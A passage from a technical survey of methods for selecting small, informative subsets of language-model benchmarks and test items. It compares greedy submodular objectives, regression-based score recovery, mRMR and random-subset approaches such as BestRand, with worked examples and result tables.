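$$F(A\cup\{v\})-F(A)\;\ge\;F(B\cup\{v\})-F(B).$$

For example, a second mathematics benchmark usually tells a tester less once the suite contains a first one.

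If $F$ is monotone and submodular and the empty set has value 0, greedy selection reaches at least $1-1/e$ of the best possible value, about 63%. The proof is short. Let $S^*$ be the best set of $k$ benchmarks and $S_i$ the greedy set after $i$ picks. Adding all of $S^*$ to $S_i$ would give a value of at least $F(S^*)$, because $F$ is monotone. By submodularity, the members of $S^*$ add no more together than the sum of what each would add alone. None of them adds more than the next greedy pick, since that pick is the best available. Therefore

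$$F(S^*)-F(S_i)\;\le\;\sum_{v\in S^*}\bigl[F(S_i\cup\{v\})-F(S_i)\bigr]\;\le\;k\,\bigl[F(S_{i+1})-F(S_i)\bigr].$$

Each pick thus closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best set. After $k$ picks, the gap is at most a fraction $(1-1/k)^k < 1/e$ of $F(S^*)$. With five picks, the selected set is guaranteed to attain at least 67% of $F(S^*)$.

A tester can get a better guarantee by using more computation. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, studied methods that try every possible starting set of $q$ elements and complete each one greedily. For five picks, trying every first pick raises the guarantee from 67% to 75%, and trying every first pair raises it to 82%. They proved that no algorithm with the same order of computations can guarantee more. These guarantees are for the worst case, and greedy selection comes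 much closer to the optimum on real score matrices.

### Four objectives

The four objectives below all use the correlation matrix $R$ of standardized scores. As before, $R^2(j\mid A)$ is the share of benchmark $j$'s variance that a linear regression on the benchmarks in $A$ explains. It equals 1 if $j$ is in $A$.

*Facility location* gives each benchmark credit for its best single stand-in among those selected:

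$$F_{\text{FL}}(A)=\sum_j \max_{i\in A}\,\max(r_{ij},0).$$

The name comes from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Negative correlations count as zero.

*Explained variance* lets the selected benchmarks work together:

$$F_{\text{EV}}(A)=\sum_j R^2(j\mid A).$$

*Entropy* measures how much the selected scores vary independently of one another. For normally distributed scores it depends on the determinant of their correlation matrix, so the objective is

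$$F_{\text{H}}(A)=\log\det R_{AA}.$$

Greedy selection then always adds the benchmark that the selected ones predict worst.

*Mutual information* measures how much the selected scores reveal about the unselected ones. With $\bar A$ for the unselected benchmarks, it is

$$F_{\text{MI}}(A)=\tfrac12\bigl[\log\det R_{AA}+\log\det R_{\bar A\bar A}-\log\det R\bigr].$$

Adding benchmark $v$ changes the objective by half the logarithm of a ratio. This ratio is the share of $v$'s variance that the selected benchmarks leave unexplained, divided by the share that the other unselected benchmarks leave unexplained. The objective therefore increases most when the selected benchmarks predict $v$ badly and the other unselected benchmarks predict it well.

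| Objective | Monotone | Submodular | Guarantee for greedy selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | yes | yes | at least 1 − 1/e of the best value |
| Explained variance | yes | no | depends on the data |
| Entropy | no | yes | only after adding a constant for each pick |
| Mutual information | no | yes | no constant share known |

Facility location is submodular because each benchmark's credit can only grow as the set grows, leaving less for the next pick to improve.

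Explained variance is not submodular, because two benchmarks can explain more together than the sum of what they explain separately. Smola gives a counterexample of this kind. Suppose a suite has a reading test, a test of mathematical word problems that depends equally on reading and mathematics, and three mathematics tests. The reading test is unrelated to the mathematics tests, so on its own it explains itself and half the variance of the word problems, a gain of 1.5. If the word problems are already in the set, adding the reading test lets the regression subtract the effect of reading from the word-problem scores. If 90% of the variance in each mathematics test comes from mathematical skill, the explained share of each rises from 45% to 90%, and the reading test's gain grows to 1.85. Facility location does not capture this effect. At that point, its gain from adding the reading test would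 be only 0.29, all of it for the reading test itself.

For explained variance, greedy selection still has a weaker guarantee. It reaches at least a fraction $1-e^{-\gamma}$ of the best possible value, where $\gamma$ is 1 for a submodular objective and smaller when benchmarks gain from being combined. For sets of two, Smola found average guarantees of 51% to 60% on four score matrices. Greedy selection did much better than this in practice. For sets of three, where every possible set could be checked, it reached on average at least 97.7% of the best explained variance and 98.8% of the best facility-location value.

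When scores are standardized, every benchmark has variance 1, and conditioning on other benchmarks cannot increase it. The entropy objective therefore never rises when the tester adds a benchmark, so the empty set is the best set of at most five. Adding a large enough constant for each pick makes the objective monotone without changing which benchmarks greedy selection chooses. But the guarantee then applies to the shifted total, and the added constants may make up much of that total.

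The mutual information between the selected and unselected benchmarks is zero when none or all are selected, so it must decrease at some point as benchmarks are added. For two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.95, it is 1.16 when either one is selected and 0 when both are. A randomized version of greedy selection draws each pick at random from the $k$ best candidates and guarantees, on average, at least $1/e$ of the best value. In Smola's test with five picks, the benchmarks selected by the randomized version predicted MMLU scores slightly worse than those chosen by ordinary greedy selection (an R² of 0.902 against 0.906), and there was no significant difference on three other matrices.

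### The four objectives on a small suite

Suppose a suite has seven benchmarks: a general exam, tests of mathematics, science and history, two nearly identical coding tests, and an outlier unrelated to the rest. The general exam behaves much like an average of the three subject tests.

| Correlation with | General exam | A subject test | A coding test | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General exam | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
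| Another subject test | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0 |
| The other coding test | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0 |

For the first pick, the general exam has a facility-location value of 4.2, the sum of 1 for itself, 0.8 for each subject test and 0.4 for each coding test. The value is 3.44 for a subject test, 3.35 for a coding test and 1 for the outlier, so facility location picks the general exam first. Explained variance, which uses squared correlations instead, also favours the general exam, with 3.24 against 2.45 for a coding test.

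All seven candidates have variance 1 at this stage, so entropy can't distinguish them. The tester has to break the tie by another rule, and choosing the candidate with the largest explained variance again gives the general exam.

The mutual information objective selects a coding test first. The other benchmarks explain about 98% of that test's variance, nearly all of it through the other coding test, and 96% of the general exam's. The objective depends only on the unexplained share, on a logarithmic scale, and a smaller share gives a higher value. The coding test's 2% gives 1.96, and the general exam's 4% gives 1.61. The objective does not account for the general exam being related to five other benchmarks while the coding test is closely related to only one.

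| Objective | First pick | Second pick | Variance explained in the other six after one pick | Variance explained in the other five after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | general exam | coding test | 37% | 58% |
| Explained variance | general exam | coding test | 37% | 58% |
| Entropy | general exam, by the tie rule | outlier | 37% | 45% |
| Mutual information | coding test | general exam | 24% | 58% |

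Entropy and the coverage objectives, facility location and explained variance, differ on the second pick. Scores on the general exam don't help predict scores on the outlier, so the outlier has the most variance left and entropy selects it. But scores on the outlier don't help predict any other benchmark. A coding test adds 1.19 to the facility-location value because it also represents its near-copy, while the outlier adds only 1.

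After three picks, all four objectives have chosen the same set: the general exam, one coding test and the outlier. At the third pick, no remaining benchmark can raise mutual information, so that objective selects the outlier only because it leaves the value unchanged, whereas a subject test would lower it. The choice of objective therefore matters most when the budget is very small.

### How Smola tested them

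Smola tested these objectives on eleven score matrices built from public results. The current version of the paper uses 50 matched splits, made by dividing the models into ten groups five times and holding out each group in turn. In each split, the remaining nine tenths of the models are the source models, which determine the means, standard deviations and correlations. Every method uses the same correlations to choose its benchmarks.

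The recovery rule treats standardized scores as draws from a multivariate normal distribution. If $z_A$ holds a target model's scores on the selected benchmarks, the estimate for the others is their conditional mean,

$$\hat z_{\bar A}=R_{\bar AA}\,R_{AA}^{-1}\,z_A.$$

Suppose the tester has run the general exam and one coding test in the invented suite. The formula then predicts the history test score as 0.8 times the standardized general exam score, and gives the coding test no weight. To predict the score on the other coding test, it puts almost all the weight (0.988) on the coding test that the tester ran.

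Real scores are not normally distributed, and statistical tests rejected normality for all 57 MMLU subjects. The harm is limited because the same formula is the best linear predictor for any distribution with those correlations. Two standard matrix completion methods predicted no better from the same selections on MMLU, MTEB or the merged leaderboards.

The random baseline applies this formula to randomly chosen benchmarks. On MMLU, Smola reports an R² of 0.860 for facility location with one subject, against 0.751 for random choice. With five subjects, the values are 0.919 and 0.890. Facility location's typical error is therefore about 25% smaller with one subject and 14% smaller with five. The results for five benchmarks on all eleven matrices follow, with an asterisk marking significant leads over random choice.

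| Score matrix | Facility location | Explained variance | Entropy | Mutual information | Random | Lead of facility location over random (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.890 | +0.028 (0.020 to 0.037)* |
| MTEB, text embedding | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.746 | 0.767 | 0.744 | +0.023 (−0.046 to 0.092) |
| MTEB, newer data | 0.764 | 0.752 | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.710 | +0.054 (0.024 to 0.084)* |
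| Nine leaderboards merged | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.503 | 0.465 | 0.563 | +0.051 (−0.025 to 0.128) |
| BenchPress scores | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.300 | −0.059 | 0.120 | −0.067 (−0.345 to 0.211) |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 1 | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.832 | 0.838 | 0.813 | +0.031 (0.020 to 0.042)* |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 0.736 | 0.738 | 0.649 | 0.680 | 0.643 | +0.093 (0.064 to 0.123)* |
| Epoch AI's collection | 0.475 | 0.458 | 0.426 | 0.183 | 0.306 | +0.169 (0.028 to 0.311)* |
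| HELM Lite | 0.719 | 0.727 | 0.729 | 0.720 | 0.669 | +0.050 (−0.063 to 0.163) |
| HELM MMLU | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.740 | +0.039 (0.001 to 0.078)* |
| HELM Classic | 0.541 | 0.352 | 0.508 | 0.450 | 0.418 | +0.123 (−0.217 to 0.462) |

The 50 sets of source models overlap, so the splits are far from independent, and the intervals allow for this. Facility location has a higher average than random choice on ten matrices, and the difference is significant on six. The exception is the BenchPress collection, where no method predicted well. On MMLU, almost any five subjects work well because nearly all the variance lies along two components. Careful choice helped more on version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard and on Epoch AI's collection, whose benchmarks are more varied.

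Facility location and explained variance perform almost equally well. Across 144 combinations of matrix and suite size, facility location was never significantly better and was significantly worse in 22, by at most 0.006. Smola still recommends facility location as the default. It has the stronger guarantee, and its gains depend only on correlations between pairs of benchmarks, so it doesn't require inverting a matrix of uncertain estimates.

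Both did better than a simpler method that Smola calls hub ranking, which picks the benchmarks most closely related to the rest without adjusting for those already chosen. Hub ranking did worse than random choice on ten of the eleven matrices, though on one by only 0.001. On MMLU, its five picks correlated with one another at 0.98 on average, so the last four added almost nothing to the first.

The advantage of careful selection depends on having enough source models. When Smola used only a tenth of the models, facility location performed almost as well on MMLU, where a tenth was about 545 models. On the merged leaderboards, a tenth was about 12 models, and facility location's R² fell from 0.614 to 0.137, level with random selection.

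The selected benchmarks can change even when prediction accuracy is stable. On MMLU, facility location picked the same five subjects in all 50 splits, but on the merged leaderboards, the picks from different splits had little in common. Even so, reselecting from a random 80% of the leaderboards' source models gave predictions as good as before. Many different sets of leaderboard benchmarks are about equally useful, so a benchmark's absence from one compact suite is poor evidence that it lacks value.

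### Why Smola withdrew an earlier recommendation

The first version of the paper recommended mutual information for small budgets. It tested only entropy, mutual information and random choice, on three matrices. With a single MMLU subject, mutual information reached an R² of 0.83, compared with 0.65 for entropy. The paper attributed the gap to entropy favouring benchmarks that differ from one another, while mutual information favours those that are informative about the rest.

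The gap came from an exact tie in entropy's first pick, not from the effect this explanation describes, though the small suite above does show that effect in the second pick. Rounding errors had broken the tie, so entropy had in effect started from an arbitrary subject. Once Smola broke the tie by explained variance, entropy beat mutual information by 0.027 with one MMLU subject, and mutual information was ahead in none of the 50 splits. For larger sets, neither was consistently better. Over the 32 settings in the main comparison, mutual information was significantly ahead in three and entropy in seven.

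Mutual information has its own weakness. It uses the logarithm of the unexplained share, so raising the explained share from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 0% to 90%. It therefore first picks a benchmark that the others predict almost perfectly, at least according to the estimated correlations. Such small differences depend on the smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which are the hardest to estimate. On the merged leaderboards, the smallest tenth of the eigenvalues supplied 98% of the quantity that decided mutual information's first pick. They supplied 4% of the same quantity for explained variance's first pick.

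### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee for facility location compares the greedy set's objective value with the best set's, both calculated from the tester's estimated correlations. It does not bound the error on a new model, which can still be large for three reasons.

A set guaranteed to have a high objective value may still predict poorly, because the objective may be a poor measure of predictive accuracy. To check this, Smola drew 30 random sets of five benchmarks in each split and ranked them by each objective and by their actual R². On MMLU, the rank correlation was 0.97 for explained variance, 0.81 for facility location, 0.56 for entropy and 0.29 for mutual information. On the merged leaderboards, it was about 0.3 for explained variance and facility location, and close to zero or slightly negative for entropy and mutual information.

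Even a suitable objective includes credit that doesn't help prediction, because every selected benchmark counts 1 for itself. In the invented suite, the best pair has a facility-location value of 5.39, with 2 from the pair itself and 3.39 from the other five benchmarks. With two picks, greedy selection guarantees 75% of the total, or 4.04. Subtracting the 2 points for the selected pair leaves 2.04, which is only 60% of the 3.39 that the best pair achieves on the benchmarks the tester has to predict.

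Finally, the estimated correlations may be wrong, or may not hold for the target model. Explained variance makes this easy to measure because it converts directly into a forecast. For $k$ benchmarks selected from $N$, the R² that the tester should expect on the rest is

$$R^2=\frac{F_{\text{EV}}(A)-k}{N-k},$$

provided the correlations are right. With five benchmarks, the forecast was too high by only 0.001 on MMLU but by 0.116 on the merged leaderboards. Most of that shortfall arose because many target models had no published scores on some of the selected benchmarks, a problem that disappears if the tester runs all of them. On the BenchPress scores, where the correlations themselves were poorly estimated, the forecast was too high by 0.842.

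All these splits are random, so the target models resemble the source models. When Smola instead split Epoch AI's collection into old and new models, the ranking of the methods depended on the cutoff date.

Facility location can also do poorly at predicting scores on new kinds of benchmark. Smola hid one group of related benchmarks at a time, chose five from the rest, and used them to predict the hidden group. On MTEB and the merged leaderboards, facility location did no better than random choice. When the objective included coverage of the hidden benchmarks, which still could not be selected, R² on MTEB rose by 0.040. A tester who cares about a new area should therefore add its benchmarks to the objective as soon as some source models have scores on them. If a safety benchmark has to be run regardless of its statistical value, greedy selection can start from a set that already contains it.

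Leaked test questions can also distort the correlations. Smola simulated a leak by raising the scores of 30% of the models on one benchmark by a fifth of that benchmark's range. Selection with facility location or explained variance never included the benchmark among the first five picks. Selection with entropy included it in 90% of the trials on MTEB, because the false scores made it harder to predict from the other benchmarks.

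### Selecting within a budget

So far every benchmark has counted equally toward the budget, but MMLU's subjects range from 100 to 1,534 questions. With a fixed budget of questions, a tester can repeatedly choose the benchmark with the largest gain *per question* until no other fits. This rule can fail badly on its own. Suppose the budget is 100 questions, one benchmark adds 1.2 for 10 questions, and another adds 4 for 100. The rule chooses the first because it has the better ratio, and the second no longer fits. To guard against this, the tester can compare the resulting set with the best single benchmark that fits the budget and keep whichever has the higher value. For facility location, the better of the two is guaranteed to reach about 32% of the highest value possible within the budget.

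Smola compared this cost-aware rule with three alternatives at seven budgets, from 1% to 20% of MMLU's 14,042 questions. A rule that ignored subject size did much worse at small budgets, by as much as 0.463 in R², because its first picks used up the budget on large subjects. Choosing the smallest subjects first worked almost as well as the cost-aware rule. It was slightly better at three budgets, by up to 0.006, and slightly worse at the other four. On MTEB, the cost-aware rule beat random choice significantly at only two of seven budgets.

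Selecting many small benchmarks looks less attractive once setup costs are included, because a tester has to install each benchmark, load its data and check its output. When Smola added a fixed cost per benchmark equal to the median benchmark's cost, cheapest-first selection fell behind at all but one of the feasible MMLU budgets and trailed by 0.190 on MTEB at the smallest budget.

The number of questions can also be a poor proxy for the number of tokens a suite uses. HELM records how many tokens each benchmark uses. The rank correlation between tokens and number of questions was 0.83 across the MMLU subjects in HELM, but only 0.14 across the benchmarks in HELM Lite, which differ much more in length. Taking token use into account during selection usually improved the predictions for a given number of tokens.

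One of these experiments bears on Perlitz and colleagues' advice to keep every benchmark and cut the number of items in each. Using results for 395 models on 28,659 items, Smola compared running a few whole benchmarks with spreading the same number of questions at random over all 62, and used correlations between benchmarks to fill in the missing results. From 800 questions upward, whole benchmarks predicted the full set of scores better, with a difference of 0.043 in R² at 12,800 questions. When setup costs were included, whole benchmarks did better at every budget large enough to run one. Part of this advantage comes from the weakness of the alternative, since items chosen uniformly at random incur the setup cost of almost every benchmark. Smola did not test sampling many items from a few benchmarks, which might beat both approaches.

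### Choosing prompts by their text

All the methods above need scores from past models, which a new or private benchmark doesn't have. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) applied facility location to the question text instead. Its July 2026 version also introduced facility location to this problem, and Smola's later comparison adopted it from there.

They collected 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction following and tool use. They joined each prompt's question to the benchmark's grading material, such as the correct answer or the software tests. A language model converted this text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two prompts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, with negative values set to zero.

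Two adjustments make the objective usable. First, Yao and colleagues keep only the strongest similarities for each prompt. Almost every prompt is slightly similar to almost every other, so without this step a few picks would collect nearly all the available value and the rest of the selection would depend on tiny differences. But if they keep too few similarities, every candidate covers about the same small number of prompts and the selection order becomes arbitrary. The second adjustment sets the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero, so that one benchmark can't stand in for another. Removing this restriction made the results somewhat different but still better than random choice.

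The test used 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three groups of six. To estimate a model's overall score, the researchers averaged its results on the selected prompts within each benchmark and then averaged across benchmarks. They report *relative error*, the difference between the estimated and true scores as a percentage of the true score, so an error of 5% on a score of 60 is 3 points. The capability error averages the relative errors for the five subject areas, so an overestimate in coding can't cancel an underestimate in mathematics.

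| Prompts selected | Overall error: facility location | Overall error: random | Overall error: best of 12 other methods | Capability error: facility location | Capability error: random | Capability error: best of 12 other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5.0% | 8.4% | 6.0% | 14.1% | 21.3% | 19.9% |
| 120 | 5.9% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 17.9% | 17.5% |
| 160 | 5.5% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 12.7% | 17.5% | 15.1% |
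| 200 | 5.3% | 7.9% | 4.8% | 11.3% | 17.4% | 14.1% |

Facility location had the lowest error in seven of the eight comparisons, and the best competing method varied. This is a good result for a set of 200 prompts, a third of one percent of the collection. But the capability errors are still large. An error of 11.3% on a score of 60 is nearly 7 points, which is too much for comparing similar models.

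More prompts reduced the capability error but not the overall error, which was 5.0% with 80 prompts and 5.3% with 200. Random error should shrink as the sample grows, so some of the overall error is probably systematic. One possible cause is the recovery rule, which gives all selected prompts in a benchmark equal weight, even though one may represent hundreds of similar prompts and another only a few. Anchor Points corrects for this by weighting each item by the size of its cluster.

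The same recovery rule puts several of the other methods at a disadvantage. Selecting the hardest prompts produced an overall error of about 68%, but any model looks weak if its score is a plain average over the hardest questions. The comparison also used tinyBenchmarks' clustering step without the correction that turns its results into score estimates. It is therefore a fair test of prompt selection when the tester simply averages the results, but not of item response theory as a complete method.

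Response data can be fragile when there are few models. Yao and colleagues learned item descriptions from the models' answers and compared the resulting similarities across the three groupings of models. The rank correlation ranged from 0.92 on one benchmark to 0.30 on another. Text embeddings avoid this problem because they don't depend on the choice of models.

The method depends partly on past results, because the researchers used the scores of 12 models to decide how many similarities to keep. They used no other scores to choose prompts, but someone with a new benchmark would have to borrow this setting from elsewhere. They also tested the method on only three groups of target models, all from the same few developers and the same period as the models used for tuning. With 80 prompts, the standard error of facility location's overall error was 1.5 points, so its one-point lead over the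 best alternative could easily be due to chance.

Text similarity also doesn't measure difficulty. Two questions can be close in wording and content and still differ greatly in how many models solve them. Yao and colleagues used the embeddings to put the 35 benchmarks in order, choosing each one for what it adds to those before it. MMLU came first and MMLU-Pro twenty-fifth, because the two cover much the same subjects. That would be a poor order for testing strong models, since MMLU-Pro is harder and can still separate models that all score near the top of MMLU. The guarantee of greedy selection applies here too, but it covers only how closely the chosen prompts resemble the rest of the collection in wording and content.

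## Whether careful selection beats random sampling

Random sampling often comes close to the careful methods. With five MMLU subjects, for example, facility location beat random choice by only 0.03 in R². A method's accuracy can come from how it chooses the items or from how it estimates the full score from them. With about thirty source models, an estimation rule fitted to their results seems to reduce score errors more than selection does, though good selection reduces them further. With only five source models, most careful methods do no better than a plain average of random items, and the best one reduces the average error by about a sixth.

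### Regression on a random sample

The simplest procedure is to draw items at random and average the target model's results. Over many draws the errors cancel out, but the tester makes no use of the source models. With regression, the tester compares how the source models did on the chosen items with how they did on the whole benchmark, and fits a weight $w_j$ for each item:

$$\hat y = w_0 + \sum_j w_j x_j,$$

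where $x_j$ is the target model's result on item $j$ and $\hat y$ is the estimate of its full score.

Ordinary regression picks the weights with the smallest squared errors on the source models. This fails when there are more items than source models, which is the usual situation. With 30 source models and 100 items, infinitely many sets of weights can reproduce all 30 full scores exactly, and many of them would give absurd estimates for a new model. *Ridge regression* avoids this by adding a penalty on large weights, so that the tester minimises

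$$\sum_m (y_m-\hat y_m)^2+\lambda\sum_j w_j^2.$$

The tester sets λ by leaving out source models in turn and checking how well the others predict them. If each source model got the same result on both of two items, ridge regression gives the items equal weight, because it penalizes the sum of squared weights, which is 0.5 for two weights of 0.5 and 1 for weights of 1 and 0. The estimate therefore draws on many similar items and depends less on any one of them.

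Regression corrects two faults of the plain average. If the source models scored higher on the sample than on the full benchmark, the fitted rule subtracts the difference. The rule also pulls unusual results towards the average of past models. Suppose past full scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the sample average has a random error of 5 points. The best linear estimate then moves the sample average a fifth of the way towards the past mean, which reduces the typical error from 5 points to 4.5. However, the estimates tend to be too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest.

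Zhang, Dorner and Hardt proposed ridge regression on a random sample as a baseline. This is the right baseline for judging selection, because if a careful method beats only the plain average, its lead may come entirely from its recovery rule.

### Informative items that don't repeat one another

Bowyer and colleagues treat the whole problem as regression with feature selection, a standard task in statistics. To choose items they use *minimum redundancy maximum relevance*, or mRMR. It relies on mutual information, written $I$. The first item is the one whose results reveal most about the source models' full scores. Each later pick is the item with the highest ratio of relevance to overlap with the set $C$ of items already chosen:

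$$g(i)=\frac{I(x_i,y)}{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C} I(x_i,x_j)}.$$

For example, an item with a relevance of 0.30 and an average overlap of 0.20 scores 1.5. An item with a relevance of 0.20 and an average overlap of 0.08 scores 2.5, so the tester picks it first.

The chosen items are mostly of medium difficulty. Their plain average can therefore be far from the full score, so this kind of selection needs a fitted recovery rule. Bowyer and colleagues use *kernel ridge regression*, which gives weights to pairs of items as well as to single items. Solving both of two items may indicate more, or less, than the sum of what each indicates alone. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, but the tester never has to fit 4,950 weights, because the estimate can be written as

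$$\hat y=\sum_m \alpha_m\,(1+n_m)^2,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of chosen items that both the target model and source model $m$ solved. Only one number $\alpha_m$ per source model has to be fitted. Adding groups of three or four items made the predictions worse, probably through overfitting.

The main test used up to 448 models on seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The results below use 30 source models, spread over the range of scores, and compact suites of 10% of the items. Errors are in points.

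| Choice of items | Recovery rule | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Kendall's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR | kernel ridge | 1.93 | 1.54 | 0.835 |
| mRMR | ridge | 2.22 | 1.79 | 0.823 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | kernel ridge | 2.31 | 1.86 | 0.800 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | ridge | 2.48 | 1.93 | 0.776 |
| tinyBenchmarks clusters | weighted average mixed with a logistic model | 2.35 | 1.85 | 0.796 |
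| Random | plain average | 3.54 | 2.80 | 0.770 |
| Anchor Points clusters | weighted average | 4.88 | 3.77 | 0.744 |

For the two search rows, the researchers fitted a regression for each random subset using three quarters of the source models, tested it on the remaining quarter, and kept the subset with the smallest error.

Replacing the searched subset with mRMR's lowers the root mean squared error by 10% with ridge regression and 16% with kernel ridge. Switching from ridge to kernel ridge lowers it by 7% on the searched subset and 13% on mRMR's. The largest drop, from 3.54 points to 2.48, comes from replacing the plain average of random items with ridge on the searched subset. Some of that drop comes from the search, since ridge on a single random draw would probably do a little worse than on the searched subset. Bowyer and colleagues also tested single random draws and report that mRMR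 with kernel ridge beat them.

Anchor Points does worse than random sampling in the table, but Bowyer and colleagues found that kernel ridge regression on the same items greatly improved its estimates and those of tinyBenchmarks. Much of the weakness of Anchor Points therefore comes from its recovery rule, which weights each selected item by the size of its cluster. If one cluster holds 5% of a benchmark, a single answer moves the weighted average by 5 percentage points.

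Bowyer and colleagues chose items from four programming benchmarks using the chance of success in one attempt, then predicted the chance of at least one success in up to 64 attempts. With 5% of the items, mRMR and Anchor Points both did much better than the other methods. With 10% and 15%, Anchor Points with regression was clearly best. In another experiment, on document summaries with graded scores, mRMR was no better overall than searching random subsets. Ordinary ridge regression did better than the quadratic kernel in both experiments, perhaps because a graded score already contains detail that right-or-wrong items provide only in combination.

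For ranking models, the selection method matters more than the recovery rule. On one set of mRMR subsets, Kendall's coefficient was 0.825 with a plain average, 0.822 with kernel ridge and 0.809 with ridge. On the searched subsets, the same three rules gave 0.760, 0.779 and 0.757. A tester who wants only a ranking can therefore choose items with mRMR and average each model's scores on them, even though that average would be a poor estimate of the full score.

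### How one easy subset misleads about every model

The plain average has a weakness that testing more models can't fix. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to similarity among the models. The same items tend to be hard for different language models, perhaps because the models' designs and training data overlap. A random subset with too many easy items therefore overstates almost every model's score. The *shared shift* is the average of these errors over all the models tested.

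Suppose a tester draws $k$ of $N$ items at random and runs $M$ models on them. Let σ be the standard deviation of one model's results across items, and ρ the average correlation between two models' results. If all models have the same σ and all pairs the same ρ, the typical size of the shared shift is

$$s=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}}\;\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}}.$$

The part before the second square root is the standard error of one model's score. The second square root is the fraction of that error that remains after averaging over models.

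For 100 of 1,000 items and σ = 0.45, which corresponds to a model that solves about 72% of the items, the standard error for one model is 4.3 points. With ρ = 0.5 and 20 models,

$$s=0.45\times\sqrt{\frac{900}{100\times 999}}\times\sqrt{0.5+\frac{0.5}{20}}\approx 0.45\times0.0949\times0.725\approx 0.031,$$

or about 3.1 points. With an unlimited number of models it would still be 3.0 points. If the models' results were unrelated, 20 models would bring it below 1 point.

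This explains why random sampling usually works but occasionally fails badly. The mean absolute error over the models is always at least as large as the shared shift. In the example, the shift exceeds 5 points in about 11% of draws, so the average error exceeds 5 points in at least that share of draws. The average error is about 2.4 points in a draw with no shared shift, because of errors specific to each model, and 3.4 points over all draws. Removing the shared shift completely would therefore cut the average error by only about 30% in this example.

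The shift barely changes the gaps between models, so someone choosing between two models needs to reduce the errors specific to each model, which account for the other half of the variance.

### BestRand

Ling and colleagues built a method, BestRand, to reduce the shared shift. To choose 100 items, a tester would proceed as follows:

1. Draw a pool of 400 items at random and run five existing models, called probes, on it.
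2. Draw 128 random subsets of 100 items from the pool.
3. For each subset, compare the probes' average scores with their averages on the whole pool.
4. Keep the subset with the smallest squared differences, run the target models on it and average their results.

The probes must answer 2,000 items in total, equal to two full runs of a 1,000-item benchmark. A method that needs full results from all five models requires 5,000 answers. Because the pool is itself a random sample, it has a shared shift, typically about 1.3 points in the worked example. Matching subsets to the pool can't remove this shift.

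The main test covered 70 benchmarks: 44 with text only, 16 with text and images, and 10 for agents. For each benchmark, the researchers gave every method the same five source models and tested it on up to 20 others. They kept between 2% and 50% of the items. The table shows mean absolute errors in points, and the averages are over six subset sizes.

| Method | Text, 2% of items | Text, 10% | Text, 50% | Text, average | Text and images, average | Agents, average |
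|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BestRand | 6.27 | 2.67 | 0.85 | 2.92 | 2.87 | 5.43 |
| ZipBench | 6.48 | 3.03 | 1.10 | 3.23 | 3.19 | 6.01 |
| Random, plain average | 7.37 | 3.17 | 1.05 | 3.47 | 3.24 | 6.14 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 7.45 | 3.26 | 1.45 | 3.65 | 3.40 | 6.27 |
| Anchor Points | 7.68 | 6.78 | 4.72 | 6.52 | 6.53 | 8.26 |
| SparseEval, neural network | 12.53 | 11.70 | 11.80 | 11.87 | 13.67 | 11.74 |
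| SparseEval, linear | 19.88 | 22.25 | 20.04 | 20.98 | 23.25 | 22.70 |

ZipBench adds artificial models, made by majority vote among the real ones, before it fits an item response model and clusters the items. SparseEval swaps items in and out to reduce its prediction error on the source models, then fits a linear rule or a neural network to recover the score.

BestRand lowers the average error on text by 16% compared with random sampling, while tinyBenchmarks raises it by 5%. BestRand's reduction is about half a point on average, and a fifth of a point when half the items are kept. The more useful gain may be that its error varies less from one draw to another. Ling and colleagues drew 10,000 subsets for each setting. With 10% of the items of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, random subsets had an average error of 3.52 points and a standard deviation of 1.52 across draws.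 With BestRand, the average error was 2.60 points and the standard deviation 0.74. BestRand hardly helped on GPQA, where its average error was 4.53 points, compared with 4.68 for random sampling. That would fit the theory if the hard questions on GPQA differ more from model to model, since there would then be little shared shift in scores to remove.

As the theory would suggest, BestRand doesn't improve rankings over random sampling. Averaged over subset sizes from 5% to 50%, its Spearman correlation with the full ranking was 0.922 on text benchmarks, against 0.921 for random sampling. On benchmarks with images it was 0.917 against 0.919, and on agent benchmarks it was 0.870 for both methods.

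A recovery rule could remove the same shift more directly. If the five probes score 3 points higher on a random subset than on the pool, the tester can keep that subset and subtract 3 points from every target model's average. Ling and colleagues tested neither this correction nor ridge regression on a random sample, so their results don't show whether the search through 128 subsets is needed.

SparseEval's results show how badly a recovery rule can fail with five source models. With half the items of a text benchmark, the plain average is off by about 1 point and SparseEval's linear rule by 20. The choice of items can't explain a gap that large. The linear rule learns a weight for each item, hundreds of them on most of these benchmarks, from only five examples.

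### Fifty questions in place of ten thousand

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, claim a much larger saving. Their method, EssenceBench, first drops items that closely resemble an earlier item in wording or pattern of results. It then runs a genetic algorithm, which starts with random subsets and repeatedly combines and alters the most accurate ones. To measure a subset's accuracy, they fit a smooth curve that predicts the source models' full scores from their scores on the subset, then check its error on other models. Finally, they group the items by how much each contributes to good subsets and repeat the search within each group.

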